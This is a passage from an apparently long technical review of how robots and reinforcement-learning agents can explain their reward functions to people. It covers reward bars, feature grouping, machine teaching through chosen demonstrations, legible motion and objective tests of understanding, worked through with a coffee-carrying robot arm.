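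One group saw reward bars for every possible attack, another saw saliency maps of what had most affected the agent's forecasts, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a rubric.

Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005), but this is weak evidence that bars need saliency maps to be useful. The difference between everyone who saw bars and everyone who didn't was significant (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for saliency maps was not (p = 0.086). With about 31 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from bars alone. There is also independent reason to be wary of the maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers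 use them to explain game-playing agents and found that the explanations are often unfalsifiable and can be highly subjective.

The reward bars exposed a fault that was invisible in the agent's behaviour. While trying out actions in training, the agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random. Its forecasts still included the penalties for these attacks, although by then it attacked friends only when it had no alternative. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected penalties it was not going to receive. Reward bars can therefore be faithful to the numbers the agent acts on even when those numbers are poor forecasts.

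The predictions were less encouraging. Accuracy varied a lot between decisions, and no group improved over the session. At three of the decision points, people given both explanations did worst and people given neither did best. At one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. People with no explanation could guess this from the map, while some of those with both tried to account for everything they had seen.

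People given both explanations also took longer than the extra time for each explanation alone would suggest when added together. They ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, a longer report on the same experiment, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) used the NASA Task Load Index and found that the combination imposed a disproportionately high mental load.

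Later experiments gave clearer support for reward bars. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different priorities and asked people to identify them, such as whether a simulated car put speed ahead of staying in the right-hand lane. The driving experiment had 127 participants, and a second experiment with Pacman agents had 159. Some participants watched short videos of the agent, and others saw still images with reward bars. In both experiments, participants who saw reward bars identified more of the priorities correctly.

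Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars unusually well, because a chart of the reward the agent expects from each component nearly gives the answer. Bars worked less well when two priorities were similar. One car earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. For this car, people who saw bars for randomly chosen moments got 44% of the comparisons right. Those who saw bars for the moments when the car's choice mattered most got 55% right, though the margins of error overlap. Without bars, the figures were 18% for random moments and 26% for the moments that mattered most.

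The Pacman agents also show that a list of weights can mislead people. One agent earned 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost. It concentrated on normal pills, which far outnumber everything else in the maze, but a reader of the list would probably expect it to chase ghosts. The same could happen on the desk. If the straight route passed eight newspapers, they would add 0.8 to its cost, more than the laptop, which has the largest weight. Reward bars would reveal this because they show totals for the routes the arm is choosing between.

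### Complete information and workload

Sanneman and Shah sorted reward explanations by the information they contain: the reward itself, a subset of its features, groups of features, or a decomposition. They then ran experiments to compare how well people understood rewards explained with a broad range of techniques, using reward functions with different numbers of features.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports that rewards with more features were associated with a higher workload and poorer understanding. Giving people the reward directly worked well for both simple and complex rewards, but full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload. Grouping features supported understanding better than any other approach except direct information. For complex rewards, it was also associated with a lower workload and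 better ratings from participants.

Grouping therefore helps mostly by saving people effort, so someone who can give the explanation their full attention may as well have the numbers.

Sanneman's thesis includes experiments in which participants had several tasks to perform when they received the explanation, as people working beside a robot usually do. Other experiments varied the number of agents sharing the work. The results suggested the same trade-off between complete information and workload. Grouping was again promising, but the groups had to suit the domain, the context and the user. Participants also rated scenarios with more agents more favourably. Sanneman suggests that many agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few with complicated ones. If so, interpretability depends partly on how the work is divided among agents.

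### Generating the groups automatically

The groups in the 2022 experiments were hand-made. Sanneman and colleagues wanted to generate them automatically, and used a method from information theory called the information bottleneck. Let X be whatever the reward depends on, Y the reward, and Z the label of the group that X belongs to. The method chooses the groups that maximise

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z).

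Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. The first term, informativeness, is how much information the label gives about the reward. The second, complexity, is how much it gives about X itself. β is the penalty for each bit of complexity. The word "crimson" is more complex than "red" in this sense, because it narrows down the colour further.

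In this example, X is one of the four objects on the desk, each equally likely to be in the way. To keep the arithmetic simple, Y indicates only whether the object's penalty is high (0.4 or more) or low, and β is 0.5.

| Grouping | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Score | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Electronics / paper | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
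| Laptop and newspaper / phone and notebook | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.025 |
| Each object separate | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the objects into electronics and paper shows whether the penalty is high and uses only one bit, so it gets the best score. Labelling each object separately uses a second bit but adds no information about whether the penalty is high or low. The third grouping, which might describe the left and right sides of the desk, gives no information about the penalty because each side has one high-penalty object and one low-penalty object. If β were above 1, even a useful label would worsen the score, so the method would put everything in one group.

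Informativeness treats all errors alike, so mistaking 0.5 for 0.4 is as bad as mistaking it for 0.1. Sanneman and colleagues therefore evaluated the groups by their distortion, the mean squared error of the best guess of the reward given only the label. The last column of the table gives the distortion for the actual penalties. Someone who knows only that an object is electronic would guess 0.45 and be off by 0.05 for both the laptop and the phone.

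For the experiments, the researchers listed every possible input with its reward and used existing software to generate groupings, from coarse to fine. They also generated groupings from irrelevant quantities, such as how far across a grid a square lay. These groupings had more distortion for the same complexity, so the researchers could vary distortion and complexity separately.

In the first experiment, 51 people worked with two grids of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and 1. In the "Manhattan" grid, rewards fell steadily with distance from the best square, and in the other grid they were random. For each grid, participants saw a heat map that divided the squares into between one and eight groups. They then ranked features by importance (a test of feature understanding), planned the best path from start to goal (a test of policy understanding) and rated their workload. In the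 second experiment, 47 people did similar tasks with rewards that depended on colour, planning a path to collect the most valuable coloured samples. The researchers excluded six people from the first experiment and two from the second.

| Reward | Feature understanding and distortion | Policy understanding and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
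| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smoothly varying | −0.47 | weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, in steps | −0.40 | weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

These are rank correlations, so −0.83 means that people's understanding fell quite reliably as distortion rose. When the researchers combined the two rewards in each experiment and allowed for differences between individuals, workload did rise significantly with complexity in both experiments. In the grids, workload was about 80 points for a map with a single group and rose by about 34 points with each extra bit. The result for policy understanding in the colour task was still not significant (p = 0.12).

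The results for feature understanding partly reflect the limits of the maps. Even a careful reader cannot tell from the map which of two squares in the same group is better, so a coarse or irrelevant map is bound to lower the score. Planning a path is a harder test, and the evidence from it is good for the grids but poor for the colours. This may be partly because some people found the best path in the colour task by guessing. Another possible reason is that the grid maps showed rewards on the squares people had to cross, whereas the colour maps were separate, so people had to look up each sample and carry its value back to the task. If so, marking the coffee arm's penalties on a picture of the desk should work better than putting them in a key beside it.

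The experiments also tested each explanation on few people. Each experiment had 15 possible groupings, and Sanneman and colleagues chose the number of participants to get at least three responses to each. Some groupings were deliberately irrelevant, so the results are stronger evidence that bad groups harm understanding than that automatic groups are as good as ones a thoughtful engineer would choose.

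The exact method slows down as the number of inputs grows, though faster approximations exist. It also needs the true reward function to generate good groups. This is less of a problem when explaining a robot, because the function to explain is the robot's own reward model, whether or not that model is correct.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn weights or reward bars into fluent prose and answer follow-up questions. Lu and colleagues gave one the component scores behind their robot arm's choices and asked it why the arm had picked a particular cube. In their published example, the chosen blue cube scored 0.09 higher on shape than another blue cube, but the prompt lists the difference as −0.09. Going by the listed differences, the rejected cube was better on both colour and shape. The prompt also included the correct scores, so a language model could have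 detected the conflict, but someone reading its answer could not easily tell whether it had.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) relies more on language models. One model matches the user's question to an analysis tool, and another rewrites the code of the reward function so that it reports each component separately. Two more check and debug the code, and a fifth explains the output. On a system that controls the water levels in connected tanks, GPT-4.1 matched 96.7% of questions to the right tool. The researchers assessed the explanations qualitatively. The matching result is good evidence that the system can work out what a person is asking, but not that the person understands the answer. Anyone who uses rewritten reward code should also check that the components add up to the original reward.

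When a reward model has no separate components to report, a language model can only propose reasons for its scores. *RewardExplainer* (2026) does this for reward models that compare pieces of text. It prompts the language model for features that a small edit could add or remove and that make the reward model score a text higher, even unhelpful ones such as unnecessary length. An engineer could do the same for a robot's reward model and test each proposed reason by editing the scene.

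These systems don't show whether fluent wording improves understanding or only satisfaction. Understanding can improve without satisfaction. Septon and colleagues found that people with reward bars understood the agents better than people who watched videos, but were no more satisfied or confident. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an older comparison of natural language, decision trees and other formats, highlights the benefits of counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different outcome. That suggests content may matter more than style.

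To measure the effect of wording, researchers would need to give people similar information with and without a language model, then test what they can do with it. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses this kind of design for planning software. It assigned 65 people to explanations built from templates and 66 to explanations from a language model. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £5, depending on the quality of the plans they reached. This design doesn't completely isolate the effect of wording, because people who can converse with a system may ask it different questions.

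### Choosing a format

The right format depends on what the person has to do next. Someone about to teach the robot may need only the name of a feature. In an experiment in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people answered preference queries about carrying coffee, and some first read a sentence naming the underspecified feature, such as the laptop. Merker and colleagues describe the alternative, in which the robot runs its current policy and the user has to diagnose the fault. Weights would add little at this stage because the robot doesn't yet know what they should be.

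Once the arm has learned a penalty, exchange rates are more useful, because the owner can compare them with the detours they would accept. If the owner wants to know why the arm has just taken a longer route, the reward difference explains it directly. The detour added 40 cm, and the arm will travel up to 50 cm further to avoid the laptop.

Grouped features are probably best for a co-worker with other things to do. Sanneman and colleagues suggest deciding how much workload is acceptable, finding the corresponding complexity, and choosing the groups with the least distortion at that complexity. It would also make sense to check the robot's predicted routes. If avoiding electronics usually adds 20 cm to the route, the arm avoids both the laptop and the phone, so one label for both is enough. If it usually adds 45 cm, the arm goes around the laptop but straight past the phone, and the co-worker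 needs to know the difference.

An auditor has time to study the explanation, so workload is a weaker reason to leave anything out, though there may be other reasons, such as security. Giving the auditor the full list is reasonable if it includes units and how often each penalty applies on typical desks.

Some choices need no explanation. At four of the 14 decision points in Anderson and colleagues' experiment, at least 75% of the people who were given no explanation predicted the agent's move correctly. The researchers suggest explaining on demand. The coffee arm could show its planned route by default and give the 40 and 50 cm figures only when someone asks.

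## Showing the objective through chosen behaviour

The exchange rate "up to 50 cm for the laptop" is easy to read, but the owner has to apply it again whenever the desk changes. The arm could instead carry the cup across a few well-chosen desks and let the owner work out the trade-off from its routes. People teach each other in a similar way. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found in two experiments that people behave differently when demonstrating a task than when simply doing it, and that even standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms benefit from the deliberate demonstrations.

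### Inverse reinforcement learning with the roles reversed

In algorithmic teaching (or machine teaching), a robot that already has the reward function chooses which behaviour to show a person, who infers the function by watching.

Huang and colleagues set this up as an optimisation problem. Let θ be one candidate set of reward weights and θ* the robot's actual weights. Let E be an environment, such as one arrangement of the desk, and ξ_E the route the robot takes there. The person starts with a belief P(θ) and updates it after n examples:

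P(θ | ξ_E₁, …, ξ_Eₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(ξ_E₁ | θ) · … · P(ξ_Eₙ | θ).

The robot chooses only the environments, picking those that maximise the person's final belief in θ*. In each one, it takes the route it would have taken anyway, without exaggerating.

The hard part is P(ξ_E | θ), how likely the person thinks the robot would be to take route ξ_E if θ were its reward. The simplest assumption is exact inference, in which people can tell which route is best under every θ and discard any θ for which the robot's route is not the best.

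Suppose the owner knows the arm trades off distance against close passes and thinks c is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The arm has three desks to choose from.

- On one desk the detour adds 0.05 m, and the arm takes it. It would do so with any of the five penalties, so the owner learns nothing.
- On another the detour adds 0.4 m, and the arm takes it. This rules out 0.1 and 0.3.
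- On the last the detour would add 0.6 m, and the arm goes straight past the laptop. This rules out 0.7 and 0.9.

Showing the desks with the 0.4 m and 0.6 m detours is enough to rule out every candidate value except 0.5. When there are many desks to choose from, the robot can pick examples greedily, each time adding the one that most increases the owner's belief in the true value. For an owner who simply rules out candidates, this is close to the best possible selection, because an example never rules out more candidates by being shown later.

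A real owner probably can't judge routes so precisely. Suppose they expect the arm to choose the better route usually but not always, with

P(detour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(c − extra))),

where "extra" is the length the detour adds. This is the choice model from preference queries with β = 10, except that it now describes what the person expects of the robot. The table gives the owner's belief in each value of c.

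| c | Exact learner, after the 0.4 m desk | Exact learner, after both desks | Noisy learner, after the 0.4 m desk | Noisy learner, after both desks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% | 24% | 47% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 0% | 32% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 0% | 33% | 4% |

The two desks that were enough for the exact learner to identify 0.5 leave the noisy learner with only 47% belief in that value. Desks nearer the tipping point, with detours of 0.45 and 0.55 m, raise belief in 0.5 only to just under 50%. Showing the original pair three times would raise it to 82%, but only if the owner treated each repeat as new evidence.

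After seeing only the 0.4 m detour, the noisy learner rates 0.9 as most likely, the value furthest above the true one, because a very large penalty would make any detour unsurprising. Only the desk where the arm does not take a detour corrects this overestimate.

### Teaching people a car's driving style

How well this works therefore depends on how people learn, and Huang and colleagues built several models of an approximate learner to find out. The models differ in how the learner treats a candidate θ whose best trajectory is a distance d from the one shown. A deterministic learner discards θ if d exceeds a threshold τ. A probabilistic learner multiplies the probability of θ by exp(−λd), which makes θ less likely as d grows but never rules it out.

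The models also differ in how they measure d. It can be the difference in reward, for learners who struggle to compare totals, or the average physical distance between the two paths, for learners who can't tell similar-looking paths apart. Or it can depend only on strategy, such as whether the car merges ahead of another car or behind it. The deterministic and probabilistic versions of the strategy model are identical, which leaves five models. (The noisy coffee owner is close to the probabilistic model with reward differences.)

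The models were tested on a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway with one other car. The reward had five features: distance to the other car, acceleration, deviation from the initial speed, turning, and distance from the goal. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, Huang's doctoral thesis (2019), reports that in 14,144 of the 21,216 possible scenes, or two-thirds, the car could reach its goal without interacting with the other one. The rest involved merging, a slower car in front, or a tailgater, and each of these situations allowed two strategies.

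Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched the examples selected by one of the models. They then saw six new scenes with four possible trajectories each, picked the one that matched the car's driving style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Each answer's score was its confidence rating, counted as negative if the answer was wrong. After an attention check, 161 of 191 participants remained.

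The exact-inference model chose only one example. In that scene, every other candidate reward would have produced an at least slightly different trajectory, so an ideal learner needed nothing more. People needed more, but it also mattered which model chose the examples. People scored best with examples chosen for a deterministic learner that compares physical distance, and this model beat exact inference (p = 0.025). Most of the other models did little better than exact inference, even though they showed more examples. Across conditions, the number of examples had almost no correlation with scores (r = 0.03).

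Huang and colleagues also tested whether choosing examples works better than showing random ones. A further 28 people saw eight random scenes. The best model's examples led to higher scores than the random scenes, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The single example from exact inference appeared to do worse than random.

How people generalised seems to explain this. They did well on strategies they had seen. But people who had seen the car merge ahead and never behind did worse on merging behind than people who had seen no merging at all, apparently because they concluded that the car always merges ahead. Huang and colleagues counted the "helpful" examples people had seen for each test, using a negative count if people had seen only the opposite strategy. This count correlated strongly with scores (r = 0.83).

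The researchers therefore changed the algorithm to add examples of any strategy it had not yet shown, once no further example would noticeably improve the modelled learner's belief. In a follow-up with 53 people, examples chosen using the best learner model and this coverage rule did significantly better than random examples (p = 0.049), but random scenes with one example of every strategy did not (p = 0.159).

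The evidence that people overgeneralise from one-sided examples is fairly good, although the researchers devised their count of helpful examples after seeing the results, which may have inflated the correlation. The evidence for the learner model is weaker, because it was the best of five models tested on the same data and its result (p = 0.049) would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

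In their 2019 journal version, Huang and colleagues proposed a stronger model of how people learn from the car's behaviour, which Huang's thesis describes in detail. People may both infer the reward and remember what the car did in similar scenes, and expect a trajectory only if both support it. Predictions from reward inference alone correlated with participants' confidence ratings at 0.34–0.40, and those from memory alone at 0.40. Combining the two gave correlations of 0.40–0.61, depending on the inference model. Similarly, an owner who has never seen the coffee arm pass the laptop may not expect it to, even if the routes they have seen imply that it sometimes will.

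Huang suggests that a car might have a dial that runs from defensive to efficient driving, and that a few chosen scenes for each setting could help passengers decide which they are comfortable with.

### Simpler scenes and gentler sequences

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to improve the examples with techniques from human teaching. They began by turning each demonstration into constraints on the weights. If μ is the list of feature totals for a trajectory, a demonstration implies that

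w · (μ_shown − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

for each alternative the robot could have taken. When the coffee arm accepts a detour of 0.4 m, this becomes −0.4 + c ≥ 0, so c is at least 0.4. The set of weights that satisfy all the constraints is the demonstration's behaviour equivalence class. The smaller it is, the more an ideal learner has discovered.

An existing algorithm, SCOT, finds the fewest demonstrations that make this set as small as possible. Lee and colleagues suspected that such demonstrations would also be hard to understand, and tested this with three simple grid games. In one, a robot delivers a package and avoids mud unless the detour is too long. The games used plain shapes and colours instead of pictures of mud or packages, so that people couldn't guess the rewards.

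In a first study, 54 people saw two or three low-, medium- or maximum-information demonstrations per game. They then gave the best route in 67% of new situations after low-information demonstrations, 65% after medium and 61% after maximum. These differences were not significant (p = 0.30). The ideal learner would have gained most from the maximum-information demonstrations, but people rated them the least informative.

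The second study, with 108 people and five demonstrations per game, tested two remedies. One was scaffolding, which starts with easy demonstrations and works up to hard ones. It made no difference overall (p = 0.98), and showing the same demonstrations in reverse order worked just as well. On the hardest tests, people who had seen only highly informative demonstrations did better than those with scaffolding (46% against 34%, p = 0.05). This may be because scaffolding used some of the five demonstrations on easy cases, leaving fewer for the fine distinctions that hard tests require.

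The other remedy was to choose visually simple scenes that differed as little as possible from the scene before. A learner who sees one new patch of mud and a new route can guess that the mud caused the change. This raised scores on the hardest tests from 31% to 45% (p < 0.001) but had no effect on the others. The comparison group saw scenes selected to be cluttered and dissimilar, so the benefit over an ordinary selection is probably smaller. Participants also rated the simpler sequences as more puzzling and more effortful, which the researchers attributed to the study's design.

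For the coffee arm, this would mean moving only the printer between examples, not the desk, so that the detour grows from 0.4 m to 0.6 m and the arm's route changes.

Participants' comments showed that not everyone inferred a reward. One described memorising the patterns of each level and matching the best movements to them. Two people independently classified the comments, and both found more that resembled reward inference than imitation or unclear reasoning. But the tutorials had told participants which features earned rewards, which may have encouraged them to think in terms of rewards. Someone who sees a robot in an office gets no tutorial, so imitation might be more common there.

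### Starting from what the person expects

A demonstration teaches more when it contradicts what the person would have predicted. In AIhub's *Interview with Mike Lee communicating AI decision making through demonstrations* (2024), Lee describes aiming for demonstrations that differ from people's expectations enough to teach them something, but not so much that they can't see why the robot did what it did.

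This requires the robot to estimate what the person currently believes and, from that, the route they would expect, which researchers call a counterfactual. For instance, an owner who has seen the arm take a 0.4 m detour may expect it to take a 0.6 m one as well, so the desk where it doesn't is a good next example.

Lee's group tried this with a fixed sequence in 2022. People got better at tests on the ideas that came late in the sequence but worse at tests on the early ones. The sequence may have moved on before they were ready.

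In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) therefore added tests during the teaching. Their running example is a delivery robot that is penalised as much for crossing mud as for taking three actions.

1. The robot takes a two-action detour around mud, so the person can infer that mud costs at least as much as two actions.
2. It then goes through mud when the detour would take four actions, which puts an upper limit on the cost.
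3. The person predicts the robot's route in a new scene.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the robot shows the correct route, gives another demonstration aimed at the mistake, and tests again.

To track what the person believes, the robot uses a particle filter, a collection of possible reward weights, each with a probability. A demonstration or test answer favours the weights consistent with it. Inconsistent weights become exponentially less likely the further they are from fitting, but they aren't eliminated, so the robot can revise its estimate when someone who seemed to have understood fails a test. It can also start again if the answers contradict its estimate badly enough.

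In the user study, closed-loop teaching reduced regret by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret is the reward that a person's predicted route loses relative to the best one. The improvement is substantial, but the method combines extra demonstrations, practice and corrected answers, so the result is not evidence that the choice of demonstrations was responsible. For someone who wants people to understand a robot, the combined effect may matter more than which part produced it.

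Practice could also include correcting wrong answers. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) had people correct faulty demonstrations and explain their reasoning. The coffee arm, for example, might demonstrate a 0.6 m detour and ask the owner what is wrong. The findings suggest that this helps people retain what they learned. Participants whose reasoning resembled inverse reinforcement learning made the best predictions. Narayan notes, though, that in earlier work people's understanding of complicated policies seemed to stop improving even after several kinds of help.

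A robot might adapt to how a person learns as well as to what they believe. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, proposed that the robot consider several models of the learner and work out which one fits each user. This outperformed a fixed model in simulation. The simplest version assumes that the robot can observe the person's exact beliefs after every example, but it would learn much less than that from test answers.

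### Letting people ask

A person with a specific doubt could ask what the robot would do on a particular desk, which would spare it this guesswork. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) compared asking such questions with seeing examples that an algorithm had chosen in advance.

Their 24 participants each learned about three simulated robots: one did rescue work, one navigated a room and one sorted recycling. For one robot, they watched examples selected by Huang and colleagues' method. For another, they set up situations themselves and asked what the robot would do. For the remaining robot, they could mix their own questions with examples from a new teaching algorithm. They could watch up to 25 steps of each robot's behaviour, then answered 20 questions about what it would do and one about its priorities.

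People who could ask questions tended to do better, and the mixed method beat precomputed examples for all three robots. The largest gap was on recycling, at 90% against 68%. However, the teaching method did not significantly affect how well people predicted actions (p = 0.17) or ranked priorities (p = 0.22). Because each participant used a different method for each robot, the recycling result compares two groups of only eight people. The mixed method also used a different algorithm to choose its examples, so asking questions may not explain the whole difference. But people who relied entirely on their own questions did about as well as those with the mixture, which is some evidence that the questions accounted for the difference.

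Participants' preferences were clearer. Most (92%) rated their own questions as important to their learning, and three-quarters wanted both kinds of example and control over the balance between them.

The obvious weakness of questions is that people may not know what to ask. An owner who has never thought about lids won't ask what the arm does with a covered cup. So it seems sensible to start with a few chosen examples and take questions afterwards. Designers should also expect to misjudge what people will find difficult. Many participants struggled most with the navigation robot, which had only 400 states, compared with about 80,000 for the recycling robot. Its tendency to drive backwards may have confused them.

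### Summaries of important moments

Algorithmic teaching needs a reward function and a robot that acts optimally on it. Huang points out that policies trained by imitation or reinforcement learning are not guaranteed to meet these conditions. An alternative for these robots is a policy summary, which shows what the robot does in a small set of situations.

One common rule, which Qian and Unhelkar describe, is to select the situations with the greatest importance:

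Importance(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is again the total reward the robot expects after action a. Some methods also require the situations to differ from one another. Huang's thesis uses a similar idea, critical states, in which the policy strongly prefers one action. The aim is to help people decide whether to deploy a robot and when to take control from it.

Importance is a good guide to where a mistake would be serious, but it can be a poor guide to the trade-off. For the coffee arm choosing between two routes, importance equals the difference between c and the extra length of the detour. The desk with the 0.05 m detour scores 0.45, and those with 0.4 and 0.6 m detours score 0.1 each. So the summary would feature the desk from which the exact learner learned nothing about c. It would reassure the owner that the arm avoids the laptop when the detour is short, which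 may be all some owners want to know.

### Legible motion reveals a goal

Robots can also show people what they are about to do by how they move. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers distinguish predictable motion, which matches what an observer expects, from legible motion, which makes the robot's goal easy to infer before the movement is complete.

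Suppose two coasters stand side by side at the far end of the desk. A predictable arm heads straight for the left one, while a legible arm swings out to the left early so that someone watching can tell within the first few centimetres which coaster it is heading for. This helps a co-worker who wants to put down a mug, but it doesn't show how far the arm would travel to avoid a laptop. It could even mislead someone trying to infer c, because if the laptop is on the right, the arm looks like it is swinging left to avoid it.

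Motion can also show why a robot is stuck. In Huang's thesis, a simulated arm that can't lift a heavy cup keeps its hand on the cup and raises its elbow. People who saw such attempts understood the task and the cause of the failure better than people who saw the robot repeat the failed action.

Words are more effective if the aim is only to announce the robot's next move. Cohen and colleagues showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next.

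| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Spoken phrase | about 82% |
| Written phrase | about 88% |

Guessing among the six answers would have scored about 17%, so people who saw no signal had essentially no idea. Body movement helped a lot, although it left people slightly less confident than no signal did. The comparison favours words because the phrases named the action (for example, "turning left") and because noise or a bad viewing angle matters less in an online video than on a street. The body movements were also not optimised for legibility. Still, leaning left is a weak substitute for speech if a robot can say that it is turning left.

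The experiment doesn't settle whether a robot should state its trade-offs or demonstrate them, because no participant had to predict what the robot would do in a new kind of scene.

### How chosen examples mislead

People may watch for different features from those the robot optimises. Huang tested this with simulated learners. When the learners ignored one of the car's features, such as sudden braking, teaching became much less effective because some of the car's choices no longer made sense to them. Similarly, an owner who hasn't noticed the laptop might conclude that the arm is meant to stay near the wall. Naming the feature in a sentence before the first example would probably prevent this and take little effort.

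A selection can also leave out rare situations. A twelfth of Huang's driving scenes involved a tailgater, so a person watching eight random scenes would have about an even chance of seeing none. An algorithm can search for such scenes, but only among those it has been given. If none of the demonstration desks has a phone on it, the owner will learn nothing about phones. The coverage rule has the same limit, because someone must first recognise the strategies it should cover.

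The selection may also make the robot look more careful than it is, even when every example is genuine. Suppose an arm has c = 0.3 and the showroom desks all have detours that add 0.25 m. The arm avoids the laptop every time. An exact learner with the same five candidates can rule out only 0.1, and the remaining four average 0.6, twice the true penalty. More examples make the noisy learner's estimate worse. After ten such desks, the learner's average estimate is about 0.74, and their belief in the true value has fallen below 1%.

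This can happen without intent to deceive, because the people who design explanations are easily satisfied with them. In an account by MIT AeroAstro, Serena Booth describes a confirmation bias in the field, in which researchers design a method, think it looks good and release it. Booth and colleagues recommend also teaching people where an explanation does not apply.

For the coffee arm, a simple precaution is to show the longest detour it accepts alongside the shortest one it refuses. Merker and colleagues distinguish choosing informative behaviour from showing users what a robot has learned so far, but the same two examples would also help an owner who wants to correct the arm. If it accepts a 28 cm detour and refuses a 32 cm one, an owner who wanted it to accept detours of up to half a metre can see that its limit is well short of that.

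## Testing whether people have understood

If asked, an owner who has read the coffee arm's exchange rates or watched it on a few chosen desks would probably say the explanation was clear. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out that such ratings measure people's opinions, not how useful the explanation is for a given problem. They recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation, such as debugging an agent or working with one, and using ratings as a complement.

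People's opinions of an explanation can be higher or lower than their performance would suggest. Septon and colleagues' reward bars and Lee and colleagues' simpler sequences both raised people's scores without raising their opinions of the explanations. People can also misread an explanation in the same way as each other. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants saw explanations of a game-playing agent and had to identify its goal. With SARFA, a kind of saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, when the agent was trying to lose a life, people most often said that it was trying to eat dots. The answers were not scattered, which suggests that the maps misled participants rather than leaving them uninformed. People who have reached a definite but wrong conclusion have little reason to report being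 confused.

### Four kinds of question

Researchers mostly use four tests. For the coffee arm, they might look like this.

| Test | What the owner does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ranking | Puts the laptop, phone and newspaper in order of importance to the arm | Overlap with the true order |
| Prediction | Says which route the arm will take on a new desk | Share correct |
| Preference | Says which of two routes the arm would score higher | Share correct |
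| Best demonstration | Draws the route the arm would score highest | Reward lost, on a scale from worst to best |

In every test, the owner has to answer by the arm's standard, even if they disagree with it. The instructions should make this plain, because otherwise an owner who understands the arm but wants something else could get a low score. Sanneman and colleagues note that feature ranking and best demonstration measure understanding when scored against the robot's reward, and alignment when scored against the person's own wishes.

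Feature ranking breaks each order into pairwise comparisons, such as "laptop above phone". If W_H is the person's set of comparisons and W_R the robot's, the score is

FR = |W_H ∩ W_R| / |W_H ∪ W_R|,

the number of comparisons in both sets divided by the number in either. The arm puts the laptop above the phone and both above the newspaper. An owner who swaps the laptop and the phone shares two comparisons with the arm. The union has four, because it contains both "laptop above phone" and "phone above laptop", so the score is 2/4 = 0.5.

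A score of 0.5 may seem low for one mistake, but it is not far above the 0.4 that people would average by ordering the three objects at random. A study therefore needs to report what people score without an explanation.

A ranking also can't show that a person thinks the robot uses a feature it doesn't, because the list contains only features it does use. Sanneman and Shah proposed two tests that can show this. In one, people describe in their own words how the robot decides. In the other, they pick the relevant features from a list that includes decoys, then weight them. An owner who wrongly thinks the arm also avoids the pot plant would score lower on both.

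Best demonstration compares the person's route with the best and worst routes available:

BD = 1 − (R(best) − R(person's)) / (R(best) − R(worst)).

Take the desk where the clear route is 1.4 m long. The detour scores −1.4 and the straight route past the laptop −1.5. Suppose the worst route allowed wanders for 2 m and still passes the laptop, for −2.5. An owner who draws the straight route scores

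1 − (−1.4 + 1.5) / (−1.4 + 2.5) = 1 − 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.91.

The desk posed one real question, whether the arm would go around the laptop. The owner got it wrong and scored 91%.

### Choosing the scale and the scenes

The score of 0.91 is high largely because the worst route is so bad. If the test allowed a rambling 10 m route, the same mistake would score 0.99, and if it offered only the detour and the straight route, the mistake would score 0. Leaving the worst route out of the formula doesn't solve the problem. The version that Sanneman and Shah proposed in 2021 divided the lost reward by R(best) alone, which works when rewards are positive. For the coffee arm, where R(best) is negative, it gives 1 − 0.1/(−1.4) ≈ 1.07, so the owner would score higher for making the mistake than for drawing the perfect route.

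The choice of desks matters just as much. An owner who believes that c is 0.3 when it is 0.5 will choose correctly on most desks. They will be wrong only where the detour adds between 0.3 and 0.5 m, and each mistake will lose at most 0.2 in reward. Choices on desks near the tipping point show what someone believes about c, but mistakes there lose little reward. Mistakes about a 5 cm detour would lose more, but hardly anyone who has heard of the laptop penalty makes them. It therefore seems best to report the share of correct choices on desks either side of the tipping point, and the lost reward separately.

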